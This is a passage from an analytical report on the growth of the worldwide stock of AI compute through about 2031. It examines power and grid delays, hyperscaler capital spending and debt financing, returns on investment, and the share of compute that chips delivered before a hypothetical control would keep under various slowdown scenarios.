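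On the other hand, the IEA has measured less growth in electricity use than Epoch AI's chip sales suggest. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, in line with the agency's projections, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more. The rated power of all the AI chips sold grew 2.2-fold that year. A constant delay between delivery and use would not explain the difference, because it postpones growth without reducing it. Either the delay is getting longer, or the IEA's category includes a lot of equipment that Epoch AI does not count. If the delay is getting longer, power may already be slowing the growth of compute in use, even though shipments show no sign of it.

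The agency's forecast is therefore more useful as a warning about delays than as an estimate of the stock in 2030. The agency raised it slightly, from 950 TWh in April 2026 to about 1,000 TWh in November.

### Delays in grid connections and equipment

A developer can build a data centre in two to three years, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long, according to O'Sullivan. A data centre begun at the start of 2027 could be ready in 2029 or 2030 but, if it needed a new line, might not get grid power until between 2031 and 2033. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

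The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (June 2026 slides) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, and shows them on a timescale that runs to six years. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for US data centres by 2030, so the turbine shortage also affects data centres that buy from the grid.

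More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include wind and solar farms and batteries as well as large users such as data centres, so much of the queue would add to the electricity supply. The large number of applications also slows approvals, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

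The queues also include projects that developers will never finish. Local opposition is growing, and the IEA expects some planned data centres to fall through. But an abandoned plan does not necessarily mean less compute, because the company may put the same chips somewhere else. The total capacity that comes into use each year matters more for the growth of the stock.

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how a company can get around a delay. With its first 100,000 H100s, Colossus had a peak demand of about 150 MW, and it drew 5% of the local utility's peak load. xAI then doubled the number of chips to 200,000. It ran gas generators while it waited for the grid to supply 300 MW.

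### How much power the largest training runs would need

A large training run is harder to power than the same number of chips spread around the world, because its chips have to work closely together. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, studied this demand with Epoch AI in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). The report estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used 100 to 150 MW, compared with 22 MW for GPT-4. It projects 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

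The projection uses a simple formula:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

A longer training run spreads the same work over more days, so it needs fewer chips and less power at once. In recent years training compute has grown about 4-fold a year, while each year runs have become 1.26 times as long and leading chips 1.4 times as efficient. Power should therefore have grown 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year, which is close to the just over twofold growth Epoch AI measured.

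EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow more slowly, by 10% to 20% a year, because the longest runs already last over 100 days. With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and efficiency improving by 33% to 52%, power would grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year.

These projections are of demand, and EPRI did not model in detail how much power utilities could supply. It warned that such growth could not last, since doubling every year means a thousandfold increase in a decade. Developers could get around local power limits by splitting a training run between several sites. They have already kept training synchronised between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

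EPRI estimated that all US data centres running AI had a combined capacity of 5 GW in August 2025 and would have more than 50 GW by 2030, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. The 5 GW figure looks low compared with Epoch AI's later count, which implies about 13 GW worldwide at the end of 2024. The 50 GW figure for the United States would fit within the roughly 120 GW that the IEA's outlook implies for the world.

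A lack of large sites could therefore slow training runs without slowing the growth of the stock of AI compute, because companies could still put chips in many smaller data centres and use them to run finished models.

### Why power may be a delay and not a ceiling

AI companies can afford to pay a lot for electricity because it is a small part of a data centre's cost. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs $876 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Patel estimates that such a site costs $50 billion to build and equip, or $10 billion a year if the owner spreads it over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by about 8%.

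The same arithmetic explains why companies build their own gas plants. The IEA finds that a data centre without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because it has no other supply when a turbine stops. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, a plant with 50% spare capacity would cost $3.75 billion for a 1 GW site. If leaving the equipment idle would cost $10 billion a year, the plant pays for itself by letting the site open four and a half months earlier.

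AI companies can outbid other buyers for turbines, but the shortage will remain while factories take time to expand. The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is always quicker than waiting for the grid. Only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks had begun clearing land or building by April 2026. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that figure refers to generating capacity, it could serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand after allowing for the spare turbines. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the 90 GW of AI capacity in the IEA's outlook, but less than a tenth of the 270 GW that Europe 2031's path adds by 2030.

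Flexible demand could help more, because grids have spare capacity for most of the year. Suppose a grid can carry 10 GW, and demand stays below 9 GW except for 100 hours a year. A new 1 GW data centre could connect without a new line if its operator agreed to stop drawing grid power during those hours, and it would still have grid power almost 99% of the time. During those hours, it could run on batteries or generators, or pause work that can wait.

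The IEA says batteries at data centres could reach 20 to 25 GW by 2030. It estimates that flexible connections, together with technology that gets more out of existing lines, could let grids connect up to 1,600 GW of the projects now in queues. That total includes power plants and storage, and reaching it depends on regulators changing their rules.

Companies can also build in countries whose grids have more spare capacity. Distance to the customer matters little for much AI work, although recent attacks on data centres in conflict zones give owners a reason to be careful about location. The world is not close to running out of electricity. A stock of 300 GW at half use would draw 150 GW on average, around 4% of current world electricity use.

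These arguments are convincing about the long run but weaker for the years before 2030, when power lines and turbines ordered now will only be starting to arrive. The IEA similarly thinks bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely in the near term, but that demand could be higher after 2030 as investment relieves them. So growth might slow in 2027 or 2028 for lack of power and pick up again in the early 2030s, unless [a shortage of chips](#) has become the tighter limit by then.

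### More compute from the same amount of power

Even if the power available for new chips stops growing, the compute they add can keep rising, because each generation does more work per watt. EPRI averaged the efficiency gains of leading AI chips (40% a year) and a broader set of GPUs (26%), and used the result, 33%, as its lower estimate for future hardware.

The table applies that rate to a scenario in which data centres can power 18 GW of new AI chips every year, the average implied by the IEA's outlook. The scenario starts with the stock at the end of 2025, and owners retire no chips. New chips in 2025 supplied about 0.79 million H100e per gigawatt.

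| End of year | Power of the stock | Growth in power | Compute of the stock | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | – | 20 million H100e | – |
| 2026 | 48 GW | 1.6-fold | 39 million H100e | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | 66 GW | 1.4-fold | 64 million H100e | 1.6-fold |
| 2028 | 84 GW | 1.3-fold | 97 million H100e | 1.5-fold |
| 2029 | 102 GW | 1.2-fold | 142 million H100e | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | 120 GW | 1.2-fold | 201 million H100e | 1.4-fold |

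Power grows fourfold over the five years and compute grows tenfold. Chips delivered by the end of 2025 would still use a quarter of the stock's power in 2030 but provide only about a tenth of its compute. If total power were also fixed, owners could add compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

The result depends on how fast efficiency improves. EPRI calculated that Nvidia's B200 was 62% more efficient than the H100, or 27% a year over two years. Epoch AI's figures imply 47%, or 21% a year, because Epoch lists the B200's rated power as 1,200 watts instead of 1,000. At 21% a year, the stock in 2030 would be about 150 million H100e, and chips from before 2026 would make up 13% of it.

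EPRI's higher estimate of 52% a year assumes that developers switch to 8-bit arithmetic for training, which could double the useful work a chip does per watt. H100e already measures 8-bit speed, so the switch would not increase the size of the stock in H100e or change the share that old chips hold.

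## Could financing or weak returns slow the growth?

Even if factories and power companies can keep up, growth could slow if buyers can't pay for enough chips. Most of the money comes from a few large cloud companies as capital expenditure (capex), which here mostly means spending on data centres and the chips in them. The market research firm TrendForce tracks nine of them: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. In October 2026 it forecast that they would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and that spending would rise another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

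Company results so far fit the 2026 forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Fourth-quarter spending would therefore be about the same as third-quarter spending, which was 22% higher than in the second quarter. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it lacked money.

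### Why capex growth is not compute growth

TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by 32% in 2026 and almost 36% in 2027, far more slowly than spending. It forecasts that the value of those servers will rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, so the average server would cost about 41% more.

Newer servers are also faster. If the average server in 2027 were 41% faster, a dollar would buy the same amount of compute as in 2026, and the compute shipped would grow 1.9-fold, as much as spending on servers. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute, as Nesov assumed, the same spending would increase the compute shipped 2.7-fold.

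Memory accounts for much of the price increase. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about 270% in 2026, to six times their mid-2025 level. TrendForce also estimated that memory would make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 share is hard to believe because it would leave very little for processors. TrendForce then expected $1.3 trillion of capex for 2027, so memory would take about $880 billion, more than three quarters of the value TrendForce now gives for all servers sold worldwide that year.

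Prices can also fall. If memory made up 47% of a budget and its price halved, the same equipment would cost 24% less, and a company with a flat budget could buy about 30% more of it. Late in the decade, spending growth could therefore slow more than compute growth, whereas rising prices now make spending grow faster than the number of servers.

Capex also covers land, buildings and power equipment, which owners often pay for long before any chips arrive. TrendForce recently raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, partly because some component makers now want payment in advance, which shifts spending earlier without adding any chips that year.

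### Forecasts of a slowdown in 2027 or 2028

Several banks and research firms expect capex growth to drop sharply within two years. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) reports the forecast from the bank UBS, and *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文馨, 2026) collects most of the others. The investment firm Apollo summarises the average view of analysts in *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*.

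| Forecaster | Reported | Whose spending | 2027 | 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | July 2026 | Hyperscalers | +25% | +6% |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine cloud companies | +60% | – |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | All AI-related capex | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly spending almost flat by early 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | Hyperscalers | +50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
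| Entext | November 2026 | Hyperscalers | About +25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | November 2026 | Cloud companies | – | +12% |
| Capital Economics | November 2026 | AI investment | – | About −10% |
| Analysts' consensus, from Apollo | No date given | Hyperscalers | Much slower growth | About $2 trillion by 2030 |

JPMorgan's forecast may be milder than Morgan Stanley's for 2028, though it sounds gloomier. If quarterly spending rises steadily through 2027 at a pace that doubles it in a year, the last quarter will be 27% above that year's quarterly average. Holding spending at that level would make the 2028 total 27% higher than the 2027 total, so growth of only 12% would mean that quarterly spending was falling.

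The consensus is that growth will slow but stay positive. Going from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030 takes growth of 19% a year.

To convert these forecasts into a stock of chips, we start with 60 GW at the end of 2026, including 30 GW added that year, and assume at first that the cost per gigawatt stays the same. JPMorgan forecasts capacity directly. It expects the industry to add 151 GW of data centres from 2027 to 2031 for $7 trillion, and the table spreads this evenly over the five years.

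| Spending after 2026 | Added in 2028 | Stock at end of 2028 | Growth of the stock in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +60%, then +12% (TrendForce, then Morgan Stanley) | 54 GW | 162 GW | 1.5-fold |
| +60%, then −10% (TrendForce, then Capital Economics) | 43 GW | 151 GW | 1.4-fold |
| +25%, then +6% (UBS) | 40 GW | 137 GW | 1.4-fold |
| Even additions to 2031 (JPMorgan) | 30 GW | 120 GW | 1.3-fold |

If spending fell by 10% in 2028, the stock would still grow by 40% that year, because the industry would be spending far more than it did when it bought most of the existing chips.

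The first three rows are probably too high. JPMorgan's figures work out to $46 billion per gigawatt, close to Patel's $50 billion. At $46 billion, TrendForce's $1.5 trillion for 2027 would buy 33 GW instead of 48 GW, and growth in 2028 would be about 1.4-fold in the first row and 1.3-fold in the second.

JPMorgan's forecast of $7 trillion over five years averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same amount it expects for 2027, so the forecast is in effect a plateau. On that path, the stock's growth would slow to 1.25-fold a year in 2029, two years earlier than in Europe 2031, and the stock would be about 210 GW at the end of 2031 instead of roughly 370 GW.

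### How far earlier forecasts missed

Analysts have predicted a slowdown before. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that cloud providers' capital spending would grow 24% in 2026, after 61% in 2025. A month later, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised the forecast to 40%. TrendForce then raised it to 61%, and in May to 79%, according to its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). The forecast is now 106%.

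The forecast rose from $520 billion to $957 billion, but TrendForce also added ByteDance to its list between the two estimates. Comparing growth rates avoids most of that problem. Forecast growth rose from 24% to 106%, which implies 66% more spending from the same base. If spending in 2028 were also 66% above the level implied by Morgan Stanley's 12% growth forecast, it would grow 86% that year, to over $2.8 trillion.

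Higher prices explain some of the miss, though. In early August TrendForce expected capex to grow by about 90% in 2026 and AI server shipments by 31%, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). By October it had raised its forecast for capex growth by 16 percentage points and for shipment growth by only about one. TrendForce noted in May that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capex to higher component costs.

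Other forecasts have also looked too low. In August JPMorgan raised its forecast for growth in data-centre capex at the big US cloud companies from 63% to 80% for 2026, and from 40% to 50% for 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通：AI资本开支或达5.5万亿美元，联想服务器业务盈利拐点确认* (2026). UBS's total of $673 billion for 2026 is already less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend.

This record is a good reason to doubt UBS's 25% forecast for 2027, since companies have already placed many of the orders. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because companies funded the earlier unexpected spending largely from their own cash, and they are running out of it.

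### Spending more than cash flow

In the third quarter of 2026, cash capex at the four largest US spenders was 108% higher than a year before, while their operating cash flow grew by 10.4%, according to 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Their capex exceeded their operating cash flow by about $25 billion, and only Microsoft still generated enough cash to cover its spending.

If their cash capex was close to Fitzgerald's figure of $210 billion, their operations generated about $185 billion in cash in the quarter, or $740 billion at a yearly rate. Another 10% of growth would raise that to about $815 billion in 2027. If capex then reached Goldman Sachs' figure of $1.2 trillion, they would need nearly $400 billion from other sources, before paying any dividends.

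The rating agency S&P expects all six companies it counts as hyperscalers (the four plus Oracle and SpaceX) to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts no recovery before 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will ease in 2028, so the forecast recovery isn't independent evidence that capex growth will slow.

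Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. JPMorgan expects them to raise $450 billion for AI in 2027 from public investment-grade bonds, the debt of financially strong borrowers, up from $368 billion in 2026. It expects another $65 billion from riskier loans and bonds, and $25 billion to $35 billion from securities backed by assets such as leases. Together, these make up about 39% of the $1.4 trillion it forecasts for the year.

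JPMorgan thinks the bond market is close to the most it can absorb, and its forecasts fit that view. In June it expected $5.5 trillion of AI spending by the end of 2030, with $4.1 trillion of it from debt, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026). In November it expected $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, with $2.9 trillion from equity, mostly the companies' own cash flow. That again leaves $4.1 trillion for debt. The periods differ somewhat, but the total rose by $1.5 trillion and JPMorgan assigned all of the increase to equity.

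Bond buyers have become less eager. According to Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, cited by Masoni, the cover ratio (investors' orders divided by the bonds on offer) fell from nearly 5 in February 2026 to below 2 in July. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) found credit strategists worrying that years of heavy and poorly signalled borrowing would strain investors' portfolios.

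A cover ratio a little under 2 still means nearly twice as many orders as bonds. Companies can also attract buyers by offering higher interest. An extra percentage point on $450 billion of debt would cost $4.5 billion a year, less than 0.4% of $1.2 trillion in capex. A gradual rise in borrowing costs would probably not stop the largest companies from investing, but a sudden loss of confidence could. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back and turn the boom into a long bust.

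JPMorgan suspects the strongest companies are borrowing heavily now to keep their cash in case the economy weakens. If so, these companies could keep spending for some time after bond buyers lost interest.

### Who lends against chips

Some of the debt is taken on by special-purpose vehicles rather than by the cloud companies themselves. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate firm that a cloud company can set up to borrow money, buy the building or the chips, and lease them back to it. The lease payments repay the lenders. To reassure them, the cloud company may add a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the assets are worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. S&P warns that such arrangements make it harder to judge how much a company owes.

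JPMorgan says loans cover 85% of a project's cost on average. For a $50 billion site, that is $42.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion from the owners, so a 15% fall in the site's value would wipe out the owners' stake. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, and the lender's best protection is a customer with a long contract and the money to honour it. Lenders will have to accept more of this risk. JPMorgan expects that by 2031 the financing needed for GPUs could be four times that needed for power supply.

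Neoclouds such as CoreWeave depend most on lenders. CoreWeave still makes a loss and plans to raise at least $4 billion through a new loan. But JPMorgan estimated in August that smaller data-centre companies, including neoclouds, will spend only about $90 billion in 2026, which is less than a tenth of spending by the nine companies TrendForce tracks. If lenders stopped lending to these smaller companies altogether, total capex would fall by about 9%. It would fall much further only if the hyperscalers decided to spend less.

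Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would also find it hard to change their plans quickly, because they have committed more than $3 trillion to future leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. These contracts run for years and make a collapse in spending in 2027 unlikely, although some cover power or buildings that a company could use for fewer chips than it planned.

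### What AI would have to earn

How much does this investment have to bring in? A rough answer takes three steps:

1. AI servers make up about half of capex in 2026 and 60% in 2027, going by TrendForce's totals. Suppose the servers have to pay for themselves in five years and everything else in fifteen, with a return of 10% a year.
2. Each dollar spent on servers must then earn 26 cents a year after running costs, and each dollar spent on the rest 13 cents.
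3. The $957 billion of 2026 therefore has to earn about $190 billion a year, and the $1.5 trillion of 2027 about $320 billion. Together that is some $510 billion a year by 2028.

This treats all capex as spending on AI, which overstates the target. Using a shorter life for the chips would raise it.

Operating cash flow at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is growing by 10.4%, or about $70 billion, a year across all their businesses, including advertising. On the same assumptions, the hyperscalers' 2025 capex, about $380 billion by UBS's figures, needs to bring in $76 billion a year. The growth in cash flow would roughly cover that if AI produced all of it. The four companies' 2026 capex will need to bring in about another $145 billion a year, so their cash flow would have to grow about twice as fast as it does now, and faster still for 2027.

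Revenue from renting out compute is growing fast. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 财闻's *微软Azure首秀超预期，谷歌营收利润遭双杀* (2026). Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports growth of 168% at CoreWeave and 121% in Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Those two grew from small bases and together bring in about $44 billion a year at their latest quarterly rates. But return on invested capital fell at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, according to 中财网's *海外云厂商AI投入加速 云业务收入超预期* (2026). The analysts it cites attribute the fall to spending that comes before revenue and expect it to be temporary.

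There is no sign yet of unwanted capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive says the company is largely sold out through 2027, and it has $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Rents for older chips have also risen. JPMorgan concluded in August that growth depended more on whether suppliers could deliver than on demand.

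Full data centres show that AI developers want more compute at today's prices. Their ability to keep paying depends on how much their own customers spend, and some of their money comes from investors who expect that revenue later. Claims of extreme demand also probably overstate it, because a customer who needs one data centre may well ask several providers for it. For example, the television host Jim Cramer relayed a claim that CoreWeave was ten times oversubscribed for 2027.

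Shareholders seem unsure. By November 2026, CoreWeave's shares had fallen 23% over the year and Oracle's 34%, despite full order books. A few buyers are also becoming more careful. 文馨 reports that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 GW of data centres, and that Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028.

### Longer waits for each larger step

Epoch AI has a separate argument for a slowdown, based on how long investors have to wait to learn whether AI will pay off. It would apply even if returns were eventually high.

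A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. Each of these rounds takes at least as long as the lead time, which is the time between planning a project and putting the finished AI model on the market. Epoch AI estimates that lead times get longer as the sums grow:

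| What limits the next step | One developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Re-equipping a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
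| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the value of compute adds roughly a year to lead times. When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035, an average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. The delay is about five years because the added waiting accumulates from one tenfold increase to the next. If each increase delayed the total by only one year, the delay would be under two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases.

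Epoch AI lists several ways its argument could be wrong. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for a product. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one or two years, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. A government-backed crash programme or widespread automation could shorten lead times further. Epoch AI thinks the effect might be only half as large as it estimates, though it is confident of the direction. It applies the argument mainly to a developer's total compute, and thinks the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

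Investors have not behaved this way so far. Cloud companies doubled their capex in 2026 and signed contracts for years ahead before seeing what the previous round earned. If Alphabet's capex grew from about $200 billion in 2026 at UBS's modest rates of 25% in 2027 and 6% a year after that, it would total about $1 trillion from 2026 through 2029. Some of that would pay for buildings and for computers that do other work, but 2035 looks late for the first company to own a trillion dollars' worth of compute.

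The lead-time estimates themselves have proved more accurate, since the newest factory TSMC is urgently building will not start mass production until 2028. The companies could start one step before finishing the last because they were spending their own profits and didn't need outside approval. But from 2027 the hyperscalers will need several hundred billion dollars a year from bond buyers and lenders, who can refuse. Much of that money will be for data centres that will not open until 2028 or later.

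## How large a share would pre-control chips keep in each kind of slowdown?

Suppose a control covers every AI chip delivered after the end of 2026, whoever buys it. Each scenario below starts with the compute of the stock on that date set to 1 and follows the total for five years. The growth rates are round numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts. Compute is in H100e unless given in gigawatts.

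- **No slowdown.** The stock triples every year, about as it did in 2025.
- **Gradual slowdown.** The stock grows 2.0-fold in 2027, then 1.8-, 1.6-, 1.4- and 1.25-fold.
- **Flat shipments.** The stock grows 2.2-fold in 2027, and chipmakers then deliver the same amount every year.
- **Halved shipments.** The stock grows 2.2-fold in 2027, and yearly deliveries then drop to half that year's level.

| Scenario | Stock, end of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Pre-control share, end of 2031 | Share if owners retire 10% a year | When the share reaches 10%, without retirement |
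|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 0.4% | 0.3% | Early 2029 |
| Gradual slowdown | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 10% | 7% | End of 2031 |
| Flat shipments | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 14% | 11% | Mid-2034 |
| Halved shipments | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 22% | 17% | End of 2040 |

Without retirement, the share is 1 divided by the stock. The column with retirement keeps each scenario's shipments the same, so owners do not buy extra chips to replace the ones they scrap. For flat shipments, it works as follows:

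1. In 2027 owners retire 0.1 of the original stock and add 1.2, so the year ends at 2.1.
2. In each later year they retire 10% of what they have and add another 1.2. The total rises to 3.09, 3.98, 4.78 and 5.50.
3. Pre-control chips only shrink. After five years, 0.9^5, or 0.59, is left.
4. The share is 0.59 ÷ 5.50, or 10.7%.

Much of the dilution happens in the first year. In the last two scenarios, the pre-control share falls to 45% by the end of 2027, so halving shipments from 2028 raises the final share only from 14% to 22%. Halving shipments also delays the fall to 10% by more than six years, to 2040. If 10% of chips were also retired each year, the share would reach 10% in early 2035.

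The growth assumed for 2027 is in line with what factories could deliver. The stock should reach about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, so growing 2.2-fold in 2027 would add 64 million, a little under twice the shipments of 2026. At the efficiency expected of new chips, the added chips would use about 41 GW, close to the 2027 estimate of 39 GW based on EUV machines.

Even in the gradual slowdown, shipments eventually fall. They rise from 1.0 in 2027 to 2.3 in 2030, then drop to 2.0 in 2031, because growing a stock of 8.1 by 25% takes fewer chips than growing a stock of 5.8 by 40%.

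### Old chips in a shortage

The table applies the same retirement rate to every slowdown, but the cause of a slowdown also affects how long owners keep their chips. Owners have the least reason to scrap chips when a chip shortage causes the slowdown, because the shortage raises rental prices.

The market showed this pattern for most of 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Tom's Hardware, CoreWeave's chief executive said in late 2025 that a batch of H100s were rebooked immediately after their contract expired, at 95% of the original price. In August 2026 he said that prices for older generations of chips were at or above their level years earlier.

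*‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) reports that operators responded by adding new chips and keeping the old ones for inference. Samsung Securities analysts cited in the article list extended contracts, short-term rentals and managed inference services as ways to keep earning from old chips.

If owners retire only 1% of their chips a year, the pre-control share under flat shipments is 13.9% at the end of 2031, almost the same as with no retirement. The column without retirement is therefore the better guide for a shortage. But shipments would probably still grow in a real shortage, because EUV capacity keeps growing.

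### Old chips after a bust

In a bust, buyers order fewer chips and rents fall. Some early signs of this appeared late in 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an excess of supply that had built up over a few weeks. That is too short a time to tell a bust from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, but the excess weakens the case for assuming that the summer's high rents will last.

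In a bust, a chip can keep running even if its owner goes bankrupt. If rents fell by 80% from their September 2026 level, to about $0.55 an hour, an H100 rented 90% of the time would earn an average of about $0.50 an hour. After Zeoli's running cost of $0.40 an hour, that would leave roughly $830 a year. If the first owner had borrowed $40,000 to buy the chip and its share of the server and network, this income could never repay the loan. But a buyer who paid $2,500 for the same equipment in a bankruptcy sale would recover the money in about three years, so the H100 would keep running.

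Running costs would also fall in a bust, because empty data centres would push down the fee for space. Zeoli's figure for that fee makes up $0.36 of an A100's $0.46 hourly running cost. An owner with spare space would pay little more than $0.10 an hour for power, and could keep an A100 running at a rent of about $0.11 an hour, compared with $0.51 at the 2026 fee. A retirement rate of 20% a year is therefore probably near the top of the range, even in a severe bust.

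The loans could slow resale. *The Second Contract*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), examined credit agreements at the neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale. The agreements let the companies sell some assets in the ordinary course of business, but not GPU servers. Lenders relied on revenue from customers' contracts for their security. If those customers stopped paying, the servers could be sold only with the lenders' consent or after a default, and the chips might sit unused during the negotiations.

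*AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Linda Li of Re-Teck argues operators should plan a chip's second life before installing it, or risk holding valuable equipment that nobody uses. Re-Teck sells hardware-recovery services, so it has an interest in the warning.

Optical fibre went through a similar cycle after the telecoms crash of 2001. Carriers had laid far more cable than they could fill, and many went bankrupt. New owners bought networks for a fraction of their construction cost and put more of the fibre into use as internet traffic grew.

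Chips would probably follow the first half of that story more closely than the second. A fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. An idle chip stays the same speed while newer chips improve, so after five years in storage it may not be worth the power to run it.

If shipments halve and owners retire 1% of their chips in 2027 and 20% a year after that, pre-control chips would supply 15% of running compute at the end of 2031. The share would be 22% if buyers or the original owners ran all the idled chips. Some of those chips could be running again within months if rents recovered, so the share of running compute understates how much old compute still exists.

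Reselling chips does not change the world's pre-control share, but it can move them to another country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States. A bust there would put many used chips on the market.

### When replacing old chips pays

A limit on electricity gives owners a reason to remove chips that still earn money, because each one takes up power that a better chip could use. Electricity and space cost the same whichever chips fill a given kilowatt, and the owner has already paid for the old chips. Replacing them pays if:

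yearly rent from the new chips − yearly rent from the old chips > yearly cost of the new chips

The yearly cost includes installation, minus the resale value of the old chips. It can be roughly estimated from Patel's figure of $50 billion for a 1 GW data centre. If servers make up 60% of that, they cost $30,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years with a 10% return, that is just under $8,000 per kilowatt a year.

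The table gives the rent per kilowatt at September 2026 prices, with the chips rented 90% of the time. Each kilowatt includes the power for servers, networking and cooling. The B200 figure assumes that its compute rents at the same price per H100e as the H100's.

| Chips using one kilowatt | Yearly rent |
|---|---|
| A100s at the lowest rent | $8,000 |
| H100s | $12,400 |
| A100s at the highest rent | $12,500 |
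| B200s | $18,300 |

Replacing the cheapest A100s with B200s brings in $10,300 more a year, which is enough to cover the cost. Replacing H100s or the most expensive A100s brings in a little under $6,000 more a year, which is not enough.

Replacing pre-control chips would make much more financial sense by 2029. If computation per watt keeps improving by 40% a year in new chips, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a kilowatt of 2029 chips will supply about 3.0 H100e, compared with 0.84 for B200s. If the equipment still costs $30,000 per kilowatt, replacing a B200 pays as long as compute rents for more than about $0.46 an hour per H100e, a sixth of the H100's rental price in September 2026. Most pre-control chips will be Blackwells or TPUs of about the same age, so a power limit late in the decade would put nearly all of them at risk of replacement.

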